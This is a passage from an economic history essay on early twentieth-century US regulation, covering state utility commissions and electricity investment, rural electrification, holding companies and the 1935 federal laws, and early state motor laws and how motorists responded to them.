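Here i is the state and t is the census year. D equals 1 if the state had a working commission and 0 if it did not, so δ is the effect of moving from city to state regulation. X contains the other influences, which are growth in urban population and manufacturing, how heavily utilities had been using their generators, and how much capacity they already had per urban resident. X also includes a term for each census year, which removes the influence of anything that affected all states at once, such as the Depression. η is a state fixed effect, which removes the influence of a state's permanent features, such as its rivers or climate. υ is the error term.

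Lyon and Wilson estimated δ at −0.460 from 293 observations, with a standard error of 0.238. The estimate is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level, and its approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.93 to just above zero.

In states without commissions, private capacity grew by an average of 120 percent between censuses. Subtracting 46 percentage points leaves 74 percent, a 38 percent reduction that Lyon and Wilson describe as "almost half". This lowers annual growth from about 17 percent to about 12 percent.

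They also let the effect vary with how fast a state's towns were growing. In that version,

effect = 0.029 − 3.763 × (change in the logarithm of urban population)

At the average change of 0.14, the effect is 0.029 − 0.527, or about −0.50. The estimate implies no loss for a state whose towns had stopped growing and a large loss for a fast-growing state. The population-growth part of the estimate is significant at the 5 percent level.

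Lyon and Wilson used this version to calculate how much capacity states would have had in 1937 if cities had continued to regulate. The average regulated state would have had 75 percent more. California, whose towns were growing fast, would have had 195 percent more, and New Hampshire only 2 percent more.

Total electricity use grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1920s, so 75 percent amounts to about seven years of growth. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to the "many more years" of delay that Steidler imagined, although he blamed state regulation in general and Lyon and Wilson compared it with regulation by cities.

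### How far to trust the 75 percent

The estimate depends heavily on the fixed effects. Lyon and Wilson published seven versions that include commissions. The effect of a commission in each, worked out at average urban growth, is:

| Version | Without state fixed effects | With state fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect in every state | −0.06 | −0.46 |
| Effect varies with urban growth | −0.13 | −0.50 |
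| Effect varies, and past investment included | −0.08 | −0.51 |
| As above, with a correction for bias in short panels | | −0.47 |

Every estimate is negative, but those without fixed effects are small. The simplest version gives an estimate of −0.06 with a standard error of 0.134, so the effect could easily be zero. A standard statistical test favoured including fixed effects, which are also useful because states differ in many ways that the other variables miss.

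Fixed effects also reduce the available evidence, because they discard lasting differences between states and rely on changes within each state, which has at most seven growth figures. Lyon and Wilson count 22 states that adopted commissions between 1911 and 1915. The year terms remove much of what those states had in common, so the estimate relies heavily on states that adopted at other times or never did.

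Lyon and Wilson's unadjusted averages show that city-owned utilities also expanded more slowly under state commissions than under city regulation. This is a reason to doubt that capture explains the whole slowdown, because a city-owned plant has no private shareholders for a captured commission to enrich. Some of the slowdown probably came from timing, since most years under commissions were later years, when every kind of utility was expanding more slowly. The regressions adjust for timing, but Lyon and Wilson report them only for private utilities. Running the same regressions for city-owned plants would help test the capture explanation.

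The data also contain at least one error. Lyon and Wilson measure generator use as output divided by what the generators could have produced by running all the time. The average is 0.26, but the highest value is 2.05, which is impossible. Growth between censuses ranges from a loss of 61 percent to a gain of 820 percent. When Lyon and Wilson replaced the highest and lowest tenths of the growth figures with less extreme values and reran the regression, the effect of commissions stayed negative and significant. That check does not address errors in other variables, such as generator use.

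#### Capacity is not homes connected

Lyon and Wilson measured generating capacity, which can grow at a very different rate from the number of homes with electricity. Nearly four fifths of homes had electric light by 1940, so wiring all the rest would have raised the number of homes with light by only 27 percent. Most of the missing 75 percent in 1937 would have had to go to factories and shops, or to heavier use in homes that already had electricity. A commission could therefore have slowed the building of power stations a good deal while having a much smaller effect on how many families had electric light.

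Linked power systems also need less capacity to serve the same number of customers, because homes used the most electricity in the early evening and factories used the most during the day. Suppose a mill town needs 1,000 kilowatts at noon and 300 in the evening, while a nearby residential town needs 300 at noon and 1,000 in the evening. Two separate companies would need 2,000 kilowatts of capacity in total, while one company linking the towns would need 1,300. If commissions made it easier to join local systems, capacity would have grown more slowly without leaving customers short of power.

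Lyon and Wilson offer a partial answer. They found that electricity output also grew more slowly after states adopted commissions, which more efficient linking would not explain. This result and Hausman and Neufeld's can both be true, because states with commissions could have produced more electricity by starting ahead, even if their output then grew more slowly.

The price evidence points to a smaller loss. In Peltzman's corrected figures, a 25 percent price cut goes with a rise in output of a little over 50 percent. If demand responded that strongly, undoing Jarrell's 25 percent price rise would have increased use by about 37 percent, roughly half of Lyon and Wilson's 75 percent. This calculation is rough because it combines two uncertain numbers, but it suggests that 75 percent is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

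#### When regulation began

Lyon and Wilson assumed, as earlier economists had, that a commission took effect three years after the legislature created it. Some delay is reasonable because new commissions needed time to hire staff and hear cases. Its length matters because the censuses came only every five years. A commission created in 1913 would take effect in 1916 and count as regulating by the 1917 census, although most of the growth since 1912 would have happened before it took effect. Three years fitted the data best. Other delays gave broadly similar results, but the size and precision of the effect changed.

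A subtler problem is that states adopted commissions in different years. A fixed-effects regression compares states that are adopting commissions with all the others, including states that adopted them years before. This comparison is misleading if a commission's effect changes in the years after adoption, a problem that econometricians worked out mostly after 2012.

Suppose a commission cuts growth by 30 points in its first five years and by 10 points after that, because investors get used to it. State A adopts in 1907 and state B in 1912. In the five years after 1912, B's growth drops by 30 points while A's recovers by 20. A regression that compares B with A therefore estimates a loss of 50 points, although the largest true loss was 30. If the loss instead grows from 10 points to 30, A's growth falls by another 20 points after 1912 while B's falls by 10, so the same comparison shows a gain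 of 10 points for B.

Troesken's history fits the second case better. He argues that corruption gets worse the longer any system of regulation lasts. If commissions followed that pattern, Lyon and Wilson may have understated the harm, but there is no direct evidence of how the effect of commissions changed as they aged. Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing states that adopted commissions only with states that had not yet done so. That would be hard here, because after 1920 the comparison group would be the 13 mostly rural states without commissions.

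Given these doubts, the safest conclusion is that commissions did not speed up the building of power stations and probably slowed it, though the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The dispute over capture remains open. The investment figures are evidence against the safer-contract theory of what commissions achieved, but legislators may still have adopted commissions to make contracts safer.

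### One rulebook instead of many

The comparison with cities affects what these results mean for the patchwork argument, because cities themselves created a patchwork of regulation. By 1917 the cheapest power stations generated at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, far more than a typical city used. A company that built one had to sell to many towns, each with its own council and franchise.

Knittel, quoted by Lyon and Wilson, argued that a state commission should have lowered costs by replacing many regulators with one. A single state regulator could also prevent a town from refusing to pay its share of a plant that served several towns. The same reasoning is behind federal preemption of state law.

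If Lyon and Wilson are right, replacing the patchwork of local rules with state regulation did not speed up investment. Their result supports the claim that state regulation slowed a new technology, and it casts doubt on the claim that moving rules to a higher level of government will speed one up. A single regulator saves a company the cost of dealing with many, but it also leaves the company with only one to win over, and it can stop towns from inviting in a competitor.

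### Evidence from later years

Commissions look better by the 1930s. Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, studied utilities in cities of 50,000 or more in 1930 and 1942. He modelled supply and demand together, because price affects how much electricity people buy, which in turn affects the cost of producing it. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition all reduced prices.

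This need not contradict Jarrell. Commissions could have raised prices at first by ending competition and then lowered them later, once most cities had a single utility and only the commission kept it from charging a monopoly price. Emmons's study is also limited in what it can show about the spread of electricity because it covers later years, and two thirds of homes already had electricity in 1929.

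Emmons's sample leaves out smaller towns, which may affect the result. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, note that earlier research on large cities had found that public utilities charged less than private ones. They collected prices from more than 15,000 places, covering nearly all the electricity generated for homes, and found that the gap was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940. They compared types of ownership rather than regulation, so they do not test the effect of commissions directly. But the gap found in large cities shrank in the full data, which is a reason to be cautious about Emmons's other findings.

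Kitchens and Jaworski think that private companies kept their prices down partly because dissatisfied voters could have their city take over the service. State commissions did not always remove that threat. Under Wisconsin's 1907 law, according to Geddes, a city could still end a franchise by buying the utility's assets. The low prices that Emmons found under state commissions may therefore be partly due to the threat of a city takeover.

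### The studies side by side

| Study | Evidence | Finding | Conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler and Friedland | States in the early 1920s | Commissions changed prices by under 5% | Coding error hid a larger effect |
| Peltzman | The same data, corrected | Prices about a fourth lower, output over half higher | Statistically weak; Jarrell found that early adopters were cheap beforehand |
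| Jarrell | Early and late adopters, before and after | Commissions raised prices and profits | Price wars may have made the starting prices unusually low; Emmons found the opposite for later years |
| Hausman and Neufeld | Utility bonds, 1910–1919 | Slightly cheaper borrowing, higher output | Lyon and Wilson found slower growth in output |
| Neufeld | Timing of adoption | States with more capacity per head adopted earlier, to protect investment | Knittel found that shortages of capacity hastened adoption |
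| Lyon and Wilson | States every five years, 1902–1937 | Capacity would have been 75% higher in 1937 under city regulation | Effect is small without state fixed effects; measures generators, not homes |
| Emmons | Cities of 50,000 or more, 1930 and 1942 | Regulation lowered prices | Large cities only, after most homes had electricity |

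## Why utilities sought state commissions, and where commissions fell short

In speeches and reports, leaders of the electric industry asked for state regulation. These documents are clearer evidence of why states created commissions than studies of prices and power stations. The leaders offered to let a public body set their prices if it also kept rivals out of their territory. That bargain gave companies good reason to wire towns but much less reason to wire farms, and it broke down when electricity, or the ownership of a utility, crossed a state line. Congress dealt with both problems in the mid-1930s.

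### Insull's bargain

Samuel Insull, who had trained under Edison, became president of the Chicago Edison Company in 1892. He proposed the bargain on June 7, 1898, in his presidential address to the convention of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity*, a 1996 essay hostile to utility regulation, treats the speech as the start of the industry's political campaign.

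Insull argued that competition raises the cost of capital. It "frightens the investor", he said, so rival companies pay high interest to borrow. He said they end up merging anyway, and the merged company then has to pay interest on two sets of equipment. Suppose a single $10 million plant could serve a city, but two rivals build one each. If investors expect a 6 percent return, the city's customers must pay them $1.2 million a year instead of $600,000. If the fear of a price war raises the return to 8 percent, customers must pay $1.6 million. Insull's argument about duplicate plants has held up better than his argument about interest rates, since the bond records that Hausman and Neufeld studied show only a small saving in interest under state regulation.

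In the speech, which Bradley has reprinted, Insull wanted franchises that kept "municipal control" and was willing for the regulator to be a commission or some other body. He did not yet insist on a state commission, and his praise for a single statewide regulator came later.

Most of the executives who heard Insull preferred to go on dealing with their own cities. The spread of city-owned electric plants changed their minds. There were a little over 100 in 1890, 728 in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910. In 1907 a committee under Insull told the association's members that private companies could survive only if regulation replaced competition, because the waste of competition would lead the public to demand city ownership. The members adopted the report because they saw regulation as a lesser evil than city ownership.

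In the same year, the National Civic Federation, a body of business, labour and academic leaders that Insull had helped to found, published a three-volume study recommending legal monopoly under public regulation. John Commons, a Wisconsin economist who had worked on the study with Insull, drafted Wisconsin's model law of 1907. Ten commissions began regulating electricity in 1913 alone. Illinois also passed its law that year, and the Encyclopedia of Chicago lists the new commission among Insull's efforts to steady his relations with government.

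### Trouble with the cities

Insull had already dealt with a city council that tried to use a franchise to get money from him. According to Forrest McDonald's biography *Insull* (1962), Chicago politicians set up the Commonwealth Electric Company in 1897 and gave it a fifty-year franchise, expecting him to pay heavily to get rid of it. But he had already bought the exclusive right to American manufacturers' equipment, so the new company could not build anything, and he bought it for $50,000.

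The franchise was worth far more than that. Chicago's streetcar companies, whose own franchises were expiring in 1903, needed about $70 million to modernise, including $20 million for power stations. Platt (1991), whose history *The Electric City* draws on the records of Insull's company, writes that the lack of franchises made borrowing prohibitively expensive for the streetcar companies. Insull could borrow on reasonable terms, so he offered to finance the power stations and sell the streetcar companies electricity. His companies supplied 1.6 percent of the transit system's power in 1902 and nearly 30 percent in 1907.

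This is good evidence that investors cared about the security of a franchise, but weaker evidence that they needed a state commission, because Insull got his fifty-year franchise from the city. That franchise could no longer guarantee his price after 1905, when the Illinois legislature let cities set maximum rates for electricity as well as gas. Chicago's long fight with its gas company showed how badly city rate-setting could go. Platt blames the gas company's stubbornness for its insolvency, and contrasts it with Insull, who courted the city council and posed as a reformer.

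Technology was also making the city too small a unit for supplying electricity. Early stations used direct current, which lost so much voltage over distance that they had to be within about a mile of their customers. Alternating current removed that limit because transformers could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near customers. As power stations outgrew single cities, Insull began connecting the suburbs around Chicago.

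### Shelter from rivals, or security for investors

Bradley thinks utilities used concerns about waste and security to hide their real aim, which was to avoid competition. Chicago Edison cut its price from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, when rivals could still enter the market, and as late as 1907 about 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in the city. If one company could serve a city more cheaply than two, he argues, it would win without help and would have no reason to ask the state for protection. He says customers were not demanding regulation, so the push for commissions came from the industry.

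That last claim does not fit Chicago very well. Voters there elected a mayor in 1905 on a promise to take over the streetcars, and reformers of all kinds wanted limits on what gas and electric companies could charge. Insull did not create this anger, but he was quick to propose a response he could accept.

Neufeld bases the rival interpretation on the danger to quasi-rents, which the claim about natural monopoly leaves out. A new competitor can threaten quasi-rents as easily as a hostile council can, so a company may be the cheapest supplier in the long run and still be ruined by a price war.

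Insull said that if state regulation failed, he would rather see cities own the plants than go back to competing franchises. He may have feared rivals above all, but an investor worried about sunk capital would have the same preference, because a city that took over a plant would normally pay for it and a rival would not.

Bradley also stresses that, by Insull's count, commissions around the country approved about 90 percent of the rate increases companies requested in 1917. But wartime inflation was quickly raising fuel costs and wages that year, so a fair-minded regulator would have approved most requests too. Bradley's national price figures also don't show that commissions made electricity more expensive. The average price per kilowatt-hour fell 14 percent between 1902 and 1907, another 14 percent by 1912, and 21 percent between 1912 and 1917, the years when most states created their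 commissions. Some of the faster fall must have come from growing sales to factories, which paid less than homes, but the figures still count against the view that commissions ended the decline.

By 1919 Insull was complaining that state regulation was "at a crisis" in Illinois. He feared rate cuts for their own sake, which suggests that regulators did not simply serve the companies. Troesken's *Why Regulate Utilities?* argues from the history of Chicago's gas companies that an industry's support for a law does not settle whether the law was bad for everyone else. But in a passage that Econlib (2007) quotes, Troesken also describes capture by industry as the form that corruption took under state regulation, just as jobs for political friends were its form under city ownership.

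The companies probably wanted protection from both rivals and councils. An exclusive territory under a state commission gave them both, and nobody offered them one without the other. In return, they gave up the freedom to set prices, but in practice they could still decide which customers were worth connecting.

### The farms that companies left out

By 1930, nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, according to the Richmond Fed's short history *Electrifying Rural America* (2020). By 1935, the farm share was still only about 11 percent.

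The usual explanation is that companies neglected farmers because they were scattered and poor. The magazine Asterisk repeats this account, in which companies would build a rural line only if the customers paid the whole cost beforehand. But Morris Cooke, the engineer who first ran the federal rural program, wrote in *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935) that a farmer had to advance "most or all" of the cost. He thought the companies' idea of a sound rural line was "rather fancy" and therefore too expensive.

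Few farmers could pay for a power line, which companies said cost up to $2,000 a mile. Suppose a mile served three farms, each likely to spend $60 a year on electricity, and the company would invest three times the yearly revenue. It would put up $540, leaving the farmers to pay $1,460, or nearly $490 each. The revenue and the company's rule are invented, but the result is close to what real farmers paid. Ten farms at Dannebrog, Nebraska, built their own six-mile line in the early 1920s for an average of $600 each, according to *Nebraska and rural electrification through 1940* (Barndt, 1976). For about $500, a farmer could instead buy a home generator with a petrol engine, which needed a complete overhaul every three years and lasted about nine.

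#### What the commissions did about it

State commissions approved the terms on which companies extended their lines, so they shared responsibility for the result. Some, including Pennsylvania's, wrote uniform terms for rural extensions in the 1920s. A uniform rule spared each farmer from bargaining alone with the company, and it could spread the cost over later customers or monthly bills. But a line was still unprofitable if the farms along it were too few or used electricity only for lamps.

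A commission could go further and order a company to build. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld a New York order requiring a gas company to extend its mains to new neighbourhoods in Queens. But ordering a company to serve remote farms at a loss meant charging its customers in town more, and they far outnumbered the farmers. Commissions generally did not issue such orders.

Protected territory may have further slowed rural electrification. John Neufeld's *Selling Power* (2016), which the Richmond Fed cites, gives the lack of competition as one reason companies were slow to reach farms. In the cities, companies had hurried to claim customers before a rival did. By the 1930s holding companies controlled much of the industry, and a company could put off serving the countryside with little fear that a competitor would take it.

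Nebraska had no electricity commission, but that did not bring electricity to its farmers. A 1923 trade association survey found that only 0.6 percent of the state's farms bought power from a company or city plant, compared with 2.8 percent of farms nationally. Sparse settlement explains much of the gap, but state law also made it harder for farmers to get power.

In 1919 the legislature had let rural voters form their own power districts, which could raise money through bonds or taxes. Farmers in Platte County formed one, and the local power company sued it. The state supreme court struck down the law in 1924, ruling that it gave the districts' boards too much power over their own boundaries. In Saunders County another district had already begun supplying about 70 farms with electricity from the town of Wahoo. The legislature passed a law to rescue that district's bonds, and the court struck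 that down as well.

Other states made it hard for cities to supply power outside their borders. Asterisk reports that Illinois cities could by custom run a line up to half a mile past their limits, but longer lines meant working through complicated statutes. A court in Washington state barred a city from supplying its rural neighbours unless its own electric system was running a surplus. These rules were separate from Insull's bargain but had a similar effect, since the company holding a territory might decline to serve it while the law stopped a willing city nearby from doing so.

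### Federal loans and farmers' cooperatives

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935. The next year Congress made it permanent, with a ten-year program worth $410 million. The agency lent money but built no lines itself. Cooke wanted private companies to do the work, but their proposal exceeded his first-year budget of $100 million and reached too few farms. The companies also disliked the loan conditions.

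Farmers' cooperatives borrowed the money instead, at 2 to 3 percent interest. Only 33 electric cooperatives existed in 1930, and many states had no law under which one could operate. In 1937 the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) drafted a model statute and persuaded state legislatures to adopt versions of it.

Private companies used their territorial rights against the cooperatives. In most states a cooperative could not enter an area that a private company already served, so companies ran what farmers called "spite lines" to a few prosperous farms. This put the whole neighbourhood off limits to the cooperative and left it with the poorest customers. Insull had justified territorial protection as a way to lower the cost of service, but it was now keeping farms from getting service.

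The cooperatives' greatest advantage was the low cost of their lines. REA engineers standardised the design, spaced the poles farther apart and bought materials in bulk, and by the end of the 1930s a mile of line cost them less than $825 on average. Assuming three farms to the mile, as before, and costs spread over twenty years, a $2,000 line financed at 6 percent costs each farm $4.84 a month before it uses any electricity. An $825 line costs $2.00 at the same rate and $1.52 at the REA's typical 2.88 percent. On these assumptions, cheaper construction accounts for about six sevenths of the saving and subsidised interest for the rest.

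This suggests that the companies had overestimated the cost of the job. Their regulators had not discovered this either. A commission that set prices from a company's costs had to start with the costs the company reported, and no rival was building cheaper lines nearby whose costs would have shown that the reported figures were too high.

### Hirsh's reply

Richard Hirsh, a historian at Virginia Tech, thinks New Deal politics had too much influence on the story that utilities neglected farms. In *Powering American Farms* (2022), he uses trade journals and company records to argue that private firms quadrupled the number of farms with electricity between 1923 and 1933. Agricultural engineers at state universities, funded by the utilities, developed uses for electricity that were profitable for both farmers and companies. Hirsh adds that private firms wired more farms than the REA did until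 1950.

The quadrupling is consistent with the other figures, since four times 2.8 percent is a little over 11 percent. It amounts to growth of about 15 percent a year, so the companies had not been neglectful. But most of the growth came before 1930, when the share was already about 10 percent. It was 11 percent in 1935, so the companies' progress had nearly stopped when Roosevelt acted. The Depression is the obvious reason, and one can't tell from these numbers whether the companies would have returned to their earlier pace when it ended.

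Sources differ on how much faster farm electrification went afterwards. Asterisk says the number of electrified farms doubled in the REA's first five years, which is also about 15 percent a year. Schmalensee (2016), in *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry*, cites an Agriculture Department figure of a 230 percent increase between 1935 and 1940, or about 27 percent a year. Even by the lower estimate, the share of farms with electricity rose about 11 percentage points in five years, more than the roughly 8 points the companies had added in the ten years before 1933.

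Hirsh's comparison up to 1950 is harder to interpret because the REA also led private companies to wire some farms after 1935. Once cooperatives could claim unserved territory, private companies had a reason to get there first. The economic historian Carl Kitchens told the Richmond Fed that companies had probably expected to expand into those areas later, at their leisure.

Hirsh also points out that some farms without a power line still had electricity. In 1923 about 8 percent of Nebraska's farms had electricity from some source, more than ten times the share that bought it from a power company or city plant. Counting only these customers overstates how far behind farmers were, though a small generator and batteries were a poor substitute for a line that could run a milking machine or a refrigerator.

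In *Flip the Switch* (2015), Kitchens and Price Fishback followed counties through the 1930s to estimate the effect of the loans. They found that the loans raised crop output and productivity and helped hold up farmland values, but did much less for the rest of the local economy. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini, who studied the spread of the power grid and not just the loans, estimated that electricity was worth $2,400 per farm, or 24 percent of a typical farm's yearly income.

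Asterisk also reports that counties that got electricity early with the REA's help were still richer and more populous in 2000. But the REA checked that projects were feasible before lending, and Cooke wrote that it avoided land so poor that people ought to leave it, so the counties it chose might have done better anyway. Farmers' default rate on the loans was below 1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' belief that rural lines could not pay. The large drop in the cost of building lines helps explain the difference.

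Rural areas offer the most convincing case that state regulation slowed electrification, more because the rules protected utilities than because they burdened them. Still, more than 90 percent of American farms had electricity by 1953. A federal loan program was responsible for most of the improvement, and the state commissions stayed in place throughout.

### Power that crossed a state line

The second failure was legal. In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to sell electricity for twenty years to the Attleboro Steam and Electric Company, just over the border in Massachusetts. Narragansett delivered the current at the state line, and Attleboro resold it to its customers. Within a few years the contract price no longer covered Narragansett's costs. Rhode Island's commission worried that Narragansett's local customers would have to make up the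 loss, and in 1924 it approved a higher price for Attleboro.

Attleboro sued, and in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Co.* (1927), the Supreme Court held that the order placed a direct burden on interstate commerce. Massachusetts could not set the price either, because the sale was not a purely local matter in either state. Only Congress could regulate the sale, and it had passed no law on the subject, so the sale had no regulator. This was an especially strict application of the dormant Commerce Clause.

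Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought the matter was essentially local. Attleboro took less than 3 percent of the electricity that Narragansett produced, and Narragansett had more than 70,000 customers in Rhode Island. In 1920 the Court had let New York regulate the price of gas that a company piped in from Pennsylvania and sold directly to New York homes. The majority treated that kind of retail sale as local business, even if the gas came from another state, but considered a wholesale sale from one utility to another across a state line to be national business.

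There is little sign that the gap slowed electrification. Attleboro's customers got cheaper power because of it, and national electricity use kept growing quickly through the 1920s. The cost fell on Rhode Island, whose commission could no longer protect local customers from paying for a bad contract. The gap was also likely to become a larger problem as transmission lines lengthened and more power moved between states.

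### Companies that no single state could see

Holding companies were the larger problem. Insull's Middle West Utilities owned operating companies in about thirty states, and the usually cited figure is that eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned electric industry by the early 1930s. But a small-town utility that joined one gained access to engineers and to the money markets. Cities evidently saw some attraction too, since by 1931 they had sold or closed 1,210 of the 3,083 municipal systems that existed in 1923.

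Holding companies coped with differing state rules by owning a separate utility in each state. Each utility answered to one commission, so the holding company did not have to satisfy thirty itself. This arrangement weakened regulation, but differing state laws did little to stop firms from growing across the country, contrary to what the patchwork argument would predict.

A holding company could raise either part of C + rB, the sum that a commission let a utility collect. It could raise the yearly costs, C, by having the utility buy engineering, management or fuel from a sister company at a generous price. The commission could see the payment in the utility's books, but the records of what the service had actually cost were in another state. The holding company could also raise the investment, B, by selling property to the utility at an inflated value. If a utility with $10 million invested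 and an allowed return, r, of 8 percent wrote up its property to $12 million, its customers would owe another $160,000 a year. Jarrell, in a later study that Lyon and Wilson cite, argued that regulated utilities increased their profits by inflating the book value of their assets.

In 1932 the Supreme Court let the Kansas commission require a gas utility to justify the price it paid an affiliated pipeline before passing that price on to customers. A commission willing to do this could reject inflated charges, but it had no control over the parent company's borrowing, which was the main danger.

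Owners could control a large utility with a small investment by stacking one company on another. Suppose a utility has $100 million in assets, financed with $50 million of bonds, $30 million of nonvoting preferred stock and $20 million of voting common stock. Half the common stock, $10 million, is roughly enough to control it. A holding company buys that half and raises the $10 million in the same proportions, so $1 million of its own common stock controls both companies. If a second holding company, financed the same way, buys that $1 million of stock, then $100,000 of its common stock is enough to control the $100 million in assets.

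Debt at each level made the structure fragile. Suppose a utility earns $6 million a year and, after paying 5 percent on its bonds and 6 percent on its preferred stock, has $1.7 million left for common shareholders. The first holding company receives half, or $850,000. If the utility's earnings fall by a fifth, to $4.8 million, the holding company receives only $250,000. That exactly covers the interest on its own bonds and leaves nothing for its stockholders, even though the utility is still solvent and supplying power.

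Middle West Utilities went into receivership in 1932, during the Depression, and the collapse of companies like it wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands of shareholders, as Asterisk recounts. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the industry since 1928. In findings that ran to some 63,000 pages, it called the industry's practices "evil".

### What Congress took over in 1935

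Congress answered with the Public Utility Act of August 1935, which contained two laws. One of them, Part II of the Federal Power Act, closed the gap that the Attleboro case had opened by giving the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales of electricity. The commission, which had mainly licensed dams since 1920, now had to keep those prices just and reasonable.

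The other law, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get its approval to issue securities or buy more utilities. Service companies within a group could charge its utilities no more than cost. The act also ordered each holding company to shrink to a single connected system, with limited exceptions, and to remove needless layers of ownership. Holding companies that did nearly all their business in one state could be exempt, on the theory that the state commission could oversee them.

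Congress left the rest to the states.

| Matter | After the Attleboro case | After the 1935 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Prices to homes, shops and factories | State commission or city | State commission or city |
| Power stations and local lines | State and city | State and city |
| Wholesale sales across a state line | Nobody | Federal Power Commission |
| Holding companies' securities and mergers | States, where they had the power | Securities and Exchange Commission |

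The new federal powers covered the areas where state authority had failed, and under the act, federal regulation of power sales was to extend only to matters the states could not regulate. This narrow preemption took almost no working authority from state commissions, because the Supreme Court had already taken away their authority over interstate wholesale prices.

The federal response was also slow. Congress took more than eight years after the Attleboro decision to pass a law addressing it, and the holding companies then went to court to challenge the half of the act that regulated them. The Supreme Court did not uphold the government's power to break them up until 1946.

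## What the early state motor laws required, and how motorists responded

State motor laws are the closer test of the patchwork argument. They caused expense and trouble for touring drivers and people who lived near state lines, but there is little sign that they stopped many people from buying cars. Some of the laws also eliminated town and county rules that were worse.

### The first laws

Connecticut passed the country's first numerical speed limits for cars in May 1901. Robert Woodruff, who introduced the bill, proposed 8 miles an hour in cities and 12 in the country. The legislature thought this too severe and chose 12 and 15, according to the New England Historical Society's *Connecticut Cracks Down on the Horseless Carriage With the 1st Speed Limit*. Drivers also had to slow down for horse-drawn vehicles, and stop if the horses might be frightened. Some later histories, including Watner's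 *A Short History of Highway and Vehicle Regulations* (1998), mistakenly give the bill's limits as the law's. Watner's article was written for a newsletter opposed to government roads, but it is useful where it quotes official highway histories.

New York had acted a month earlier, with a law of April 25, 1901 that made owners register with the state and put their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. Owners supplied their own letters, and some nailed metal house letters to a piece of leather or wood. Fabry (2016), in *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates*, reports that 715 people had applied by September and 1,566 by the following April. Too many owners shared initials, so in 1903 the legislature told the secretary of state to assign numbers instead.

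By 1907, 31 states required registration, with fees from 25 cents to $25 per vehicle. New York collected only $954 in its first year, so raising money was not yet the purpose. Registration was mainly meant to identify drivers who broke the law or hurt somebody. Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer who compiled the country's motor laws, complained in *The Law of Automobiles* (1909) that motorists lent and swapped their plates. He thought registration had done little to catch drivers who sped away from an accident.

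### State laws that overrode local ones

The *New York Tribune* described motorists as "rejoicing" when the governor signed the 1901 law, even though it introduced a registration duty. Fabry explains that local rules differed so much that drivers found them hard to follow, and that many favoured people with horses. Under the new law, no local authority could ban cars from a road or set a speed limit below 8 miles an hour in cities or 15 in rural areas.

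New Hampshire shows what drivers faced where the state did nothing. Its legislature considered at least six motor bills in 1903 and passed none, so the towns wrote their own rules. Meredith limited cars to 5 miles an hour and apparently considered banning them altogether. Pittsfield set limits of 6 miles an hour in the village and 10 outside it, and Northfield also required drivers to stop for every horse. One motorist complained to the magazine *Horseless Age* that most of the trouble came from towns where nobody owned a car. The state passed a motor law in 1905.

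Missouri's first motor law, passed in 1903, required drivers to get a licence from the clerk of each county whose roads they used. A Missouri appeals court confirmed in 1905 that this meant every county. A drive from St. Louis to Kansas City crosses about ten counties. According to Huddy, the legislature had replaced this system with a general state law by 1909, and Illinois had also moved from purely local rules to a state law.

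New York went further in 1904 by barring local authorities from requiring their own licences. Buffalo nevertheless tried to charge motorists for using its streets and called the charge a tax. The state's highest court rejected it in 1908, in *Buffalo v. Lewis*, and noted that the old local rules had been conflicting and sometimes hard to understand. The legislature also acted against speed traps, in which village police earned part of their income from motorists' fines. A 1910 act sent the fines to the state treasurer, and collections then fell to "a mere trickle", according to a federal highway history quoted by Watner. The drop is fairly strong evidence that police had made many of the arrests for money.

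Other states left local power alone, or their courts protected it:

- Marin County, California, forbade cars on its country roads between sunset and sunrise. The state supreme court upheld the ban in 1905, though it expected such a rule to become unreasonable once horses got used to cars.
- Massachusetts let town officials close particular roads to cars, and its highest court approved.
- Pennsylvania's cities kept their own licences on top of the state's. Pittsburgh charged $6 a year for a car that carried one or two people and $10 for a larger one.

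In North Dakota, Valley City, Northwood and Dickinson sold their own plates for two or three dollars until the state began registration at $1 in 1911, according to North Dakota Studies' *Section 3*. The 1911 law also let town governments set speed limits.

The effect of a state motor law depended on what it replaced. In 1901, New York's law replaced a mass of village ordinances with a single registration and a guaranteed minimum for local speed limits. In rural Connecticut, where few towns may have regulated cars at all, the state law perhaps only added a new speed limit.

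### How far the states differed

Motoring clubs printed the rules to help their members cope with them. The preface to the Automobile Club of America's *The 1904 Automobile Laws of All of the United States* (1904) explained that even a novice was no longer content to drive only in his own state. The New York club also included a digest of state motor laws in its 1910 tour book. Flashbak's *1910*, an article on the digest, lists some of the extremes. Alabama required no driving licence, and Florida required no rear light. Wisconsin had a limit of 12 miles an hour, which probably applied only in towns. New Mexico, still a territory, had no motor laws.

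The statutes themselves bear out the variety.

| State | Speed | Equipment | Fees for residents | Visitors from other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1905 | "Reasonable", but 4 mph at sharp curves, bridges and crossings | Two lamps; bell, horn or whistle | $2 | Free for 30 days if licensed at home |
| North Dakota, 1905 | 8 mph in town, 25 outside | Front lights; bell or horn; muffler in towns | None until 1911, then $1 | |
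| New Jersey, 1908 | | | $3 to $10 a year for the car, $2 to $4 a year for the driver | Full fees |
| Maryland, 1910 | | | $6 to $18 for the car each year, $2 for the driver | Two free visits of seven days a year |

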